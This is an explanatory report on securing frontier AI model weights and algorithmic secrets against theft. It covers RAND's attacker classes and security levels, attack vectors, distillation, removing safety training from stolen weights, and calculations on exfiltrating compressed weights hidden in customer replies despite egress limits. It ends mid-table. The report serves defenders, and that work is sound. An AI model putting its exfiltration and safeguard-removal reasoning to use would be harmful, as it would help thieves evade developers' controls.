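# Protecting Frontier AI Model Weights and Algorithmic Secrets from Theft

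## What can be stolen from an AI developer, and who could steal it

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. A competitor, a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service might want to steal two things from it. The first is the trained model, which is stored as a very large file of numbers called the model weights. The second is the company's algorithmic secrets, its unpublished methods for building and running models. Losing either can end the company's lead. The loss can also matter for national security, because a capable enough model might help its holder with cyberattacks or weapons development, and a thief can ignore the developer's restrictions on such uses.

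Much of the field's vocabulary comes from RAND, a US nonprofit research organization. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) covers theft of the weights file and sorts possible thieves into five classes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also written for RAND, extends this scheme to the theft of methods.

### Model weights

Modern AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Together the weights largely determine what the model does with any input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how training sets them. The network processes an example, and when its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights so the network does better. In the first stage, pre-training, developers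 repeat this over billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In the second stage, post-training, they refine the model with smaller, selected datasets and with rewards for good answers.

Engineers measure a model's size in parameters, which for this purpose means weights. Computers commonly store each one in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so a model with one trillion parameters fills

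1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes.

Models of that size are already public. The French company Mistral released the weights of its one-trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Storing the parameters less precisely, at 4 bits each, reduces that to roughly 1.4 terabytes (Digital Trends, *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*). The leading American companies do not usually publish parameter counts, so open models like these are the best guide to how much data a thief would have to move.

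A model's weights are worth stealing because they spare a thief from needing the chips, data and methods required to train a frontier model. By RAND's account, a thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, meaning the layout of the network before training begins. The architecture is a weak obstacle, since a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. Running the model also costs far less than training it. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (word fragments) with a finished model.

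The number of chips needed to run a model depends on the model. For Kimi K3, Raymond (2026) estimated 12 to 16 of Nvidia's H200 processors and a total cost of 100 to 200 million yen, on the order of a million US dollars, in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？*, an article for the Japanese outlet ASCII. Most individuals could not afford that, but a company easily could. At the lower end, Meta's 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open runs on two linked Mac Studio desktop computers, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model*. Serving millions of users, or running thousands of copies at once, would take far more hardware than either of these setups.

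A thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from the system around it, which may include filters that block harmful requests and answers. Those filters stay on the developer's servers when the weights are stolen, as does any monitoring of what users do. Other safeguards, such as a trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, are part of the weights, but anyone who has the weights can remove them with further training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) states that enough further training on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so protective techniques can at best make removal onerous. The evidence comes from models that developers released on purpose, thousands of which users have retrained to disable their safeguards. A stolen model would be equally vulnerable or slightly more so. Meta gave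 Muse Spark Open extra safety training because it expected strangers to run it without guardrails, and a company that never plans to release a model has less reason to do this.

A thief who takes only the weights does not get the surrounding software that lets a model use tools, plan and work through long tasks. The stolen model may therefore perform worse at first than the product it came from. This would only delay a competent engineering team, so it offers little protection.

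### Algorithmic secrets

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished technique or piece of know-how that makes AI systems better, or cheaper to build and run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insight", which excludes weights, raw data and general knowledge that is already public. They divide these insights into three kinds, according to the stage at which they are used. The examples that follow are all published, since outsiders cannot inspect techniques that companies keep secret.

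Training methods change how a model learns. A recent example is Muon, a new optimizer, which is the rule that turns measured errors into changes in the weights. The earlier standard, AdamW, scales the change to each weight separately, while Muon works on a whole table of weights at once. It evens out the proposed change so that a few directions do not dominate, then rescales it to match the typical size of an AdamW step. In the experiments in *Muon* (2025), the new optimizer reached the same error as AdamW with 48 to 52 percent of the computation. The result agrees with earlier findings on models of up to 4 billion parameters, but these are hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, so on its own it is weak evidence about frontier models. Adoption is better evidence that the gain holds at scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, two large Chinese models,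 among the models trained with Muon.

Post-training methods improve an existing model, usually at low cost. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and further training pushes the main model toward answers that the second model scores highly. This method did much to turn raw text predictors into usable assistants.

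Inference methods make a finished model faster or cheaper to run, or improve its output. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next several tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft in one pass and keeps the part it accepts. Without the draft, the large model would need a full pass for every token.

These secrets vary widely in size. A tuning trick may take a few sentences to explain, and the two steps of Muon are nearly as short. A complete custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, more than anyone could recite. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that larger secrets are harder to steal. That must be true of theft by memory or conversation, but it is less clearly true of theft by computer. Fifty thousand lines at 40 characters each come to about 2 megabytes, which fits easily on a cheap memory stick and is a millionth of the size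 of the one-trillion-parameter weights file. A defense that watches for very large data transfers would miss the pipeline.

Valuable secrets can be small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how much a method matters and how easy it is to defend. Their main example is the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models. Experts at their workshop said an idea as compact as the one at its center could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A method also tends to exist in several forms, and a thief needs only one. A training recipe, for example, may exist as code on a server, as internal documentation and in its inventors' memories.

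A thief who takes a model's weights can use only that model, which ages as newer ones appear, while a thief who takes a method can apply it to every model they build afterward. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a thief who had obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it. That thief would have had no model to run, but could have made every later language model of their own much more usable. Moonshot reported on its Kimi blog in July 2026 that changes in design, training and data recipes had made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2, at turning computation into capability. At that rate, a rival who stole those changes could reach the same result with about 60 percent less computing power.

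Even if a stolen method cuts the cost of a training run by 60 percent, a thief still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use it, and these are expensive even for companies known for thrift. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computation for the final training run of its V3 model, which excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A thief without such resources could still sell the method to someone who has them. Post-training and inference methods are a partial exception, because many cost little to apply. A small team could use one to strengthen a model that anyone can download.

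The two kinds of theft overlap somewhat, because weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them, especially the architecture. However, even a complete description of those methods does not contain the trained weights.

### Copying a model through its answers

A third route is distillation, which takes neither the file nor the method. A developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher, and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. An outsider can do it too, by sending a large number of questions to a rival's public service and training on the replies.

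Distillation can work with very little data. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have trained highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from the best available systems. Those researchers were refining existing models, so starting from scratch would take more. Distillation also depends on having a model to learn from, so it cannot by itself surpass the best existing models. But it can bring a developer much closer to the leader, even when the leader keeps its weights closed. White House officials have accused Moonshot of using it on Anthropic's Fable, according to Digital Trends.

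Securing the weights does not stop distillation, because the copier works from the answers that the company sells and may never break into anything. RAND counts distillation among the ways to attack a model, and lists it separately from model extraction, in which an attacker tries to work out the weights from the model's responses.

### Five classes of attacker

How hard theft is to prevent depends on the attacker. RAND defined five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced these classes unchanged in 2026.

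| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack tools | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for an insider, legitimate access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
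| OC4 | 100, in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access that took decades to develop | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

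The classes mark points on a continuous scale, and each includes the capabilities of those below it. They describe operations, not organizations. An intelligence agency capable of OC5 will run most of its operations at a lower level, and the top states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. RAND also matches each class with a security level, the protection needed to stop it.

The budgets understate what states spend on these attacks. A hundred people for a year on $10 million comes to $100,000 each, which leaves little for anything beyond wages. The budget covers only the operation itself, not the tools and footholds that a state has built up over years, which are the expensive part. For the same reason, RAND warns against judging a system's safety by the cost of a single break-in, because a state that already has the tools pays much less for its next attack.

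OC3 is the oddest of RAND's five attacker categories because it includes both criminal gangs and single employees. An employee has far less money and skill than a gang but may already have the access that the gang would spend months trying to get. RAND's example of such an employee is a senior member of the research team. It grouped the two because a robust defense against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. The grouping is reasonable for weights, but it may understate the threat from insiders when the secret is a method that fits in a few sentences, since an insider can take that without mounting an operation.

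RAND's scale also counts human workers, and it dates from 2024. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers now use general-purpose AI in their operations, and that in one competition an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. One person can probably do more in a few weeks now than when RAND wrote the definitions, so an attacker with an OC2 budget may be able to do some of what once required an OC3 team.

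The thief may not be the one who benefits. An employee who steals a training method cannot use it alone, but a foreign laboratory with its own data center can. A lone hacker who managed to copy a weights file might be unable to run it, but could still post it online, where anyone with the necessary chips could use it.

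## What expert assessments say it takes to protect model weights

The most detailed public guidance on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that defined the five classes of attacker. Few thefts of frontier models are public, so the report relies mainly on interviews. The researchers consulted 32 experts: six government security specialists, six people from the information security industry, 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two insider-threat specialists.

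More than half of the experts worked, or had worked, for the kind of company that would have to follow the advice. They knew the systems firsthand, but they also had a stake in how demanding the advice was. Only two studied insider threats professionally, although the group came to agree that insiders are a major source of risk.

### How the experts scored attacks

*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways an attacker might reach the weights, which it calls attack vectors, in nine categories. It includes a method if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely to work, or if several experts testified to real cases that remain secret. For each method, the report estimates the chance that a single operation by each class of attacker would succeed. Scores run from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5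 (more than 80 percent), in steps of 20 percentage points. The table gives one example from each category.

| Category | Methods | Example | Amateur (OC1) | Criminal group or insider (OC3) | Top-priority state operation (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in software that the victim has not updated | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a login | 3 | 5 | 5 |
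| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaking the encryption or login scheme | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bypassing the main defenses | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Finding a flaw in machine-learning software | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching a computer with no internet connection | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Physical access | 7 | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 4 |
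| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with outside code that the company uses | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee | 1 | 4 | 5 |

When it announced the study, RAND (2024) estimated that an amateur has less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in machine-learning software, while the best-resourced state has more than an 80 percent chance. This software is young, changes quickly and depends on much unaudited code. In January 2024, for example, researchers revealed a flaw called LeftoverLocals, which let one program read data, possibly including model weights, that another had left in a graphics processor's memory.

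The number of attack methods with at least a 20 percent chance of success rises quickly with the attacker's capability, from 10 of the 38 for an amateur to 15 for a lone professional (OC2) and 29 for an OC3 attacker. The jump at OC3 is partly because this class includes insiders and each score reflects the most capable member of the class. A standard state operation (OC4) has at least a 20 percent chance with 37 methods. A top-priority state operation has that chance with all 38, and a better than 80 percent chance with 20 of them. By this count, nine methods are within reach of states only. *Securing AI Model Weights* gives the number as eight in one place and "about a dozen" in another, so the categories are not exact.

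The scores apply to an average technology company with only basic protection. They measure success at a step toward the weights, which may be far short of stealing them. If a theft takes three independent steps and the attacker has an 80 percent chance at each, the chance of completing all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent. Repeated attempts raise the attacker's chance of success. If each of ten independent attempts has a 20 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent.

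Nevo and colleagues set the scores by collecting estimates from experts, showing them draft numbers and then holding workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on a minority of the methods, and the researchers asked them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. The published figures are therefore a judgment about where opinion centered, not a calculated average. The researchers also overruled anyone who called an attack impossible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out. This procedure should catch large errors, but a score that drew no objections may rest on the views of very few people.

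Most of the methods have well-documented precedents outside AI. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years. The attackers installed a program that recorded the employee's keystrokes, then used a captured password to reach sensitive company material. As an example of supply chain tampering, RAND cites an attack on a prerelease version of PyTorch, a software library that many AI developers use. Someone replaced one of its components with a malicious package, which extracted data from the machines that installed it.

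Some breaches don't require a skilled attacker. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages, because an access token for its cloud storage gave access to more files than the company intended. The exposed data was 19 times the size of a one-trillion-parameter model's weights.

### The five security levels

RAND sorted defensive measures into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

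SL1 is meant to stop amateurs. A company reaches it largely by using modern cloud services and commercial security products properly. The company encrypts the weights where it can, restricts and records access to sensitive files, updates its software, and requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Nevo and colleagues advise companies at this level not to build their own security tools, since these are more likely to introduce flaws than to fix them.

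A company at SL2 applies good industry practice everywhere, so that a lone professional attacker finds no neglected system to exploit. It stores weights only on servers, never on laptops, and tracks the copies on its network. Staff log in for sensitive work with physical security keys, which resist phishing (fake messages or websites that trick people into giving up their logins). Weaker kinds of two-step login do not stop phishing, and RAND found a criminal service that could get around them on sale for $400 a month. The company also commissions outside security reviews and rewards people who report flaws. SL2 does not cover insiders, who are among the biggest remaining risks at this level.

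SL3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. Its designers assume the attacker may already have access, may know of a software flaw its maker has not discovered (a zero-day), or may have studied the system for longer than the people who built it. A company at this level therefore moves the weights to dedicated machines, limits how staff can interact with them, requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and watches continuously for unusual behavior. It also needs two independent layers of security, so that a single failure does not expose the weights.

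At SL4 the opponent is a foreign intelligence agency running an ordinary operation. Such an agency may hold dozens of zero-days, so the company relies on hardware instead of software for protection at critical points. It isolates the machines that store the weights, caps how fast data can leave them, and adopts confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. The security team must include people with experience of state attackers and be able to find zero-days itself. The company also bans personal devices near the weights, occasionally tests employees' integrity, and vets its investors. The number of independent security layers rises to four.

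SL5 is meant to defend against the few operations that the strongest states care about most. The company stores the weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use, and nobody may enter the storage area unsupervised. It builds software and hardware itself or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers, and it uses mathematical methods to verify key hardware. Executives and people who handle sensitive material get personal protection. The company uses eight independent layers of security, and overall protection matches what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence.

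The definitions become more cautious as the levels rise. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations. In 2024, *Securing AI Model Weights* said that no one could yet reach SL5 and that developing the missing measures might take about five years.

### Why the main measures work

Nevo and colleagues also made a shorter list of urgent measures for AI companies and thought most of them feasible within about a year. According to RAND, none was widely used when the study appeared. Because an attacker needs only one route to the weights, most of the measures reduce the number of routes.

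The first step is to keep few copies of the weights, all in known places. Copies tend to scatter during AI development because engineers save snapshots during training, make backups, and copy models for experiments that they later forget about. An attacker who finds one does not need to break into the well-guarded original. Uber suffered this kind of breach when attackers found copies of its user databases in a less secure part of its systems. Centralizing the weights also makes the other defenses possible, since a company cannot monitor a file it does not know exists. Without monitoring, a company may never learn of a theft, because copying leaves the original in place.

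Fewer people with access means fewer people for an attacker to bribe, threaten or impersonate. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 0.1 percent chance per year of stealing the weights through any one authorized person, independently of the others. With 1,000 authorized people, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With 30 people, it is about 3 percent.

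Two-party approval lowers the risk further because an attacker has to compromise two people. Thirty people form 435 possible pairs, so if each person independently has a 0.001 probability of being compromised in a year, the yearly risk is about 0.04 percent. In practice, people are not fully independent. Two friends might conspire, one stolen administrator account might control both approvals, or a busy colleague might approve a request without reading it. Two-party approval is still a powerful measure, provided the second person checks each request.

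Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorized to access them falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Hardened interfaces, which are small programs placed between a company's staff and the weights, ease this conflict. Most people who work with a model need to run or adjust it, but few need to read the whole file. Through the interface, a researcher can send a question or a training instruction and get back the result without direct access to the file.

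That program has to be simple, because each extra function or piece of outside code gives an attacker something else to exploit. Nevo and colleagues quote the security researcher Mark Dowd, who argues that against a persistent attacker, "the attack surface is the vulnerability." The attack surface is everything in a system that an outsider can reach or influence. For the same reason, a secure interface does little good if attackers can get in another way. Experts told RAND that even heavily protected systems may have emergency access for administrators, lawyers or law enforcement, which can open all the encryption keys at once. Some people with this access lack technical training, which makes them good targets.

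Passwords and encryption do little against employees who misuse their own access. An insider-threat program looks for suspicious behavior, such as employees opening files unrelated to their jobs. Under SL3, the company also gives staff a way to report concerns and tells them that it monitors their contact with the weights, which may deter some. The same monitoring can catch an outsider who has taken over an employee's account. It will be less useful against employees whose normal work involves moving the weights, which is another reason to keep that group small.

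Outside red teams are specialists whom a company pays to attack it. They can find gaps that the company's own staff miss because they share the designers' assumptions. At SL3, Nevo and colleagues call for an elite team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and permission to act as insiders. This access makes up for the team's limited time, since it may have only weeks to do what a real attacker would spend months or years on.

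Network isolation removes the most convenient way to reach and steal the weights remotely, but other ways remain. RAND cites a study by the security company ESET that identified 17 families of malware over 15 years that were built to reach isolated networks through USB devices. Investigators suspected state involvement in all of them. Isolation can also fail by accident: one expert said that automated tests on classified US networks detected unintended communication with the outside about 300 times a year.

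An attacker can also cause such a failure on purpose by breaking an important service and waiting for engineers to connect a repair device to the isolated network. SL5 therefore forbids such connections even when a critical service is down. This rule would be painful for a commercial AI company because its customers would have to wait for repairs. Arithmetic and laboratory tests can help determine whether isolation and data limits can keep a multi-terabyte file inside a building.

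### Turning SL3 into a list of controls

The 2024 report's security levels are deliberately loose. The report describes them as neither a complete standard nor a set of compliance rules, and many entries are short labels, such as "insider threat program." Two companies could each say they had such a program and mean very different things.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) replaces the labels at one level with 262 controls adapted from Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each control is a specific requirement that a company can assign to someone and an auditor can check. For example, one control in a separate RAND guide restricts network access for storing and transferring weights to authorized users, and another separates the systems that process weights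 from the rest of the network.

The 262 controls address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible for organized criminals and insiders. In 2024, an OC3 attacker scored above 1 on a similar number of methods, 29. RAND designed the controls so that a company can introduce them step by step within six to 12 months.

RAND's list draws on an existing government catalog whose format many security teams and auditors already know, which makes the list easier to adopt. If RAND's timetable is right, a company that started when the controls appeared could reach SL3 by August 2027, which makes delay harder to justify. The timetable is an estimate, though, and a company with thousands of researchers and scattered copies of its weights may need longer than one that planned for central storage from the start.

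### Whether SL5 is achievable

The experts agreed less about the higher security levels. They largely accepted SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed about the basics of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

This dispute is hard to settle because the word "thwart" sets no time limit. A more precise version of SL5 would require defenses that give a top-priority theft effort an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing over two years. If the risk is the same in both years, this allows a 5 to 11 percent chance of theft per year.

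Skeptics doubt that anyone could meet even this target for a file in daily use. To serve customers, a company has to load the weights onto many machines, repair those machines, update the software and hire new staff. Each change gives another opportunity to the attacker, who needs to succeed only once. The catalog of 38 methods is also incomplete, and Nevo and colleagues themselves assume that states have methods unknown to outside experts.

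Skeptics also argue that full isolation and strict limits on suppliers make work so slow and inconvenient that a company may adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. The wording of SL5 itself hints at this problem. It requires a "completely isolated network" but also strict limits on that network's external connections, which a completely isolated network would not have.

The best evidence on the other side is RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), which proposes a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities to run finished models and concludes that existing, proven technologies are enough to build them. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them partly through data diodes, devices that physically allow data to travel in only one direction. Engineers would keep the critical components as simple as possible and use mathematical proofs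 to check that they behave as specified.

This is a marked change from 2024, when RAND said SL5 was not yet possible. It also answers part of the skeptics' case, because a facility with fixed software, few connections and very few visitors gives an attacker fewer new opportunities. But those restrictions make it unsuitable for most commercial work. RAND recommends such a facility for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says the next step is detailed design and prototyping, so no attacker has yet had a chance to test one.

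Other researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, calls protecting weights from top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security and proposes special hardware to shrink the attack surface. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) instead draws on existing US government security standards.

The skeptics are probably right about a model that millions of people use through a constantly changing online service. RAND's design makes it plausible, though not proven, that a government could protect a model it uses narrowly and rarely changes. That protection would help little if the same weights were also running in an ordinary commercial data center, since a thief would steal them there instead.

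### Limits of the scores and levels

The 38 scores describe attacks on a hypothetical company. The precedents show that nearly all the methods have worked somewhere, but not how often each would work against a frontier developer. Public cases are also a biased sample and appear to understate what states can do. National security experts told Nevo and colleagues that the vast majority of the top state attacks they know about never become public. An earlier RAND study found that a zero-day typically remained secret for five years after an exploit developer found it. However, outsiders cannot check the secret cases that shaped some of the experts' opinions.

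The experts agreed much more closely about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, where the stakes are highest. They also agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was highly uncertain and could change quickly. The scores date from 2024, before the growth in AI-assisted hacking that Bengio and colleagues described, so the scores for the weaker attackers are probably too low now.

The rule that links scores to levels also has a weakness. In general, it assigns a measure to the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on the method the measure blocks, but a score of 1 can still mean a nearly 20 percent chance of success. Nine methods have that score for OC3 attackers. If each had a 10 percent chance of working and an attacker tried all nine independently, at least one would work 61 percent of the time. The authors adjusted the levels after further discussion with experts instead of applying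 the rule mechanically, so the real gap in protection may be smaller, but the scores don't guarantee that SL3 would stop most OC3 attackers.

The RAND study scores attacks only against a company at SL1, not against companies that have adopted the measures. The effect of moving to SL3 or SL4 rests on the experts' general judgment. The experts also agreed more on which measures belong at each level than on which ones contribute most. A company with 240 of the 262 SL3 controls in place therefore cannot tell from RAND's work whether it has most of the protection or has left the easiest route of attack open.

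According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stand at or just below SL3. Such a rating may describe the measures a company has in place without showing how they would hold up against a real criminal group. For example, a company can have an insider-threat program that never catches anyone, or a rule requiring two approvals that people routinely ignore. The SL4 list includes a more direct check, in which the company repeatedly tries to smuggle out its own weights, by hand and with automated tools. A successful attempt would reveal a gap that a checklist had missed, though failed attempts would not prove that a state would fail too.

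## What calculations and laboratory tests show about keeping weights inside a data center

RAND's SL4 caps the amount of data that can leave the machines holding the weights. This cap, called an egress limit, relies on the weights being large. A password is a few bytes long and a large email archive a few gigabytes, but a frontier model's weights can fill terabytes. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, an attacker cannot have stolen more than that, whatever method they used.

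Unlike most defenses, an egress limit still works when an attacker finds a flaw that the defender did not know about, provided the attacker cannot change the limit itself. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (February 2024), sketched a building that would make such tampering hard. Its outgoing cables physically cannot carry more than a set rate, and each cable has several traffic meters of different designs, so hacking one meter would not hide a theft. Guards at the single entrance search everyone who leaves, because a network cap cannot stop someone from carrying out a drive. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced a preliminary network cap in May 2025, and the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for a physical one.

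### How tight the limit can be

A company cannot set the cap below what its customers need. *Text compression can help secure model weights*, a post that accompanies the paper by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 terabyte. A cap equal to normal traffic would therefore allow someone to send out the whole model in about a day. One reader of the post used other companies' public figures to estimate both quantities at 1 to 10 terabytes, which leaves the ratio about the same.

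A cap on the total data a model sends out over its working life would make theft over the network impossible, not just slow, if that total were smaller than the model itself. Greenblatt had hoped this would be true of a company's best model, but a 1-terabyte model that sends out 1 terabyte a day for six months sends out about 180 times its own size. A lifetime cap therefore couldn't make theft impossible for a popular public service, though it might for a model that only a company's own researchers use. Greenblatt gave a 25 percent chance that the scheme could cheaply stop all theft short of physical entry, and a 60 percent chance that compressing outputs and capping uploads would at least be useful.

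Compressing the outputs lets the company lower the cap. Both ends of the cable hold a copy of a small model whose theft would not matter. The sending end uses it to predict each word of the reply, so words it predicts well take almost no data to send. Rinberg and colleagues tested this on a large collection of real chatbot conversations. An off-the-shelf small model reduced the text to 18 percent of its original size, and versions trained on particular topics reduced it to 9 percent. On competition math problems, asking the large model to shorten its answer before compression brought the figure below 4 percent. If those ratios held for all traffic, the company could lower the cap enough that a theft that would have taken one day would take 11 days at 9 percent, or about a month at 3.4 percent.

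The same researchers also tried sending only ten bits. A small model, Anthropic's Haiku, drafted an answer and asked ten yes-or-no questions about it. A large model, Opus, answered them, and Haiku revised its draft. Of the problems that Haiku had failed but Opus could solve, Haiku then solved 23 to 72 percent on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. However, Haiku did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, reaching 36.4 percent on programming problems, compared with 37.9 percent using Opus's answers, and 6.5 percent compared with 7.9 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Most of the gain came from Haiku checking its own work, and the ten bits seem to have conveyed very little of Opus's ability. The 11-fold and 30-fold reductions are a better guide to what a company could do now.

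All of this assumes the worst case, in which the thief uses the entire cap. A thief who replaced every customer's reply with stolen data would cause a total outage, and the company would notice within minutes. To continue for days, the thief has to hide data inside replies that look normal (steganography), which leaves only a fraction of the cap for stolen data.

### How long a hidden theft takes

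Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, built a simple model of this kind of theft. Their attacker has already broken into a server and can read the unencrypted weights, but cannot enter the building. The attacker uses many fake customer accounts to collect data hidden in the replies. A partial copy of the weights is worth far less than a full one, so the theft succeeds only if it finishes before anyone detects it.

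The number of days needed is

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s),

where M is the size of the model, c is the fraction of that size left after compression, E is the data each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts and s is the share of that data which can carry hidden content. If the defender has the same chance p of detecting the theft each day, the chance of finishing undetected is

(1 − p)^T.

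A thief who can smuggle out 1 megabyte per second needs 2 million seconds, or 23 days, to steal a 2-terabyte file. If the daily chance of detection is 5 percent, the thief succeeds with probability 0.95²³, or about 31 percent. Compressing the file 4-fold, which is routine for reducing the cost of running models, cuts the time to 5.8 days and raises the chance of success to 74 percent. If the thief can compress it 16-fold, the theft takes about 1.4 days and succeeds about 93 percent of the time.

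A thief's chance of success falls exponentially with the time the theft takes, so halving the data the thief can hide squares that chance. A 31 percent chance drops to about 9 percent, but a 93 percent chance drops only to 86 percent. Egress limits therefore help most when the theft is already slow.

Brown and colleagues calibrated their model to something like GPT-4, with an assumed 1.8 trillion parameters, or 3.6 terabytes. They allowed the thief 200,000 accounts and one tenth of the data sent to them, and set the daily chance of detection at 0.1 percent. Their inputs give these results:

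| Each account's daily output | Hidden data per day | Time at full size | Time at 1/32 size | Chance undetected, full size | Chance undetected, 1/32 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 188 days | 0.2% | 83% |
| Text and one image | 31 GB | 118 days | 3.7 days | 89% | 99.6% |
| Also 30 minutes of audio | 607 GB | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| Also 30 minutes of video | 23 TB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

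The kind of output affects the speed of theft even more than compression does. Adding a single image per account speeds up the theft 51-fold. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend a cheap defense in which the language model runs on servers that send out only text, while other machines produce the images, audio and video.

The percentages are much less reliable than the comparison between rows because they depend on an assumed detection chance of 0.1 percent a day. At 5 percent a day, the 118-day theft would succeed 0.2 percent of the time instead of 89 percent. The model also uses the same daily detection chance for a thief who moves 23 terabytes a day as for one who moves 0.6 gigabytes, a limitation that Brown and colleagues acknowledge. This probably makes the faster thefts look safer for the thief than they are. However, a very fast theft can succeed even when the defender notices it,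 if it ends before anyone can respond.

### How far weights can be compressed

A thief can compress a model's weights so heavily that the model barely works, move the small file out, and repair the damage later with further training. Engineers who compress a model for normal use can't go that far, because they need it to run in compressed form. Brown and colleagues tested this method of theft on two small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They measured the results with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects on which guessing scores 25 percent.

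| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction | MMLU score | Recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5 | None |
| | 2.03 | 7.9-fold | 55.5 | 1 billion tokens |
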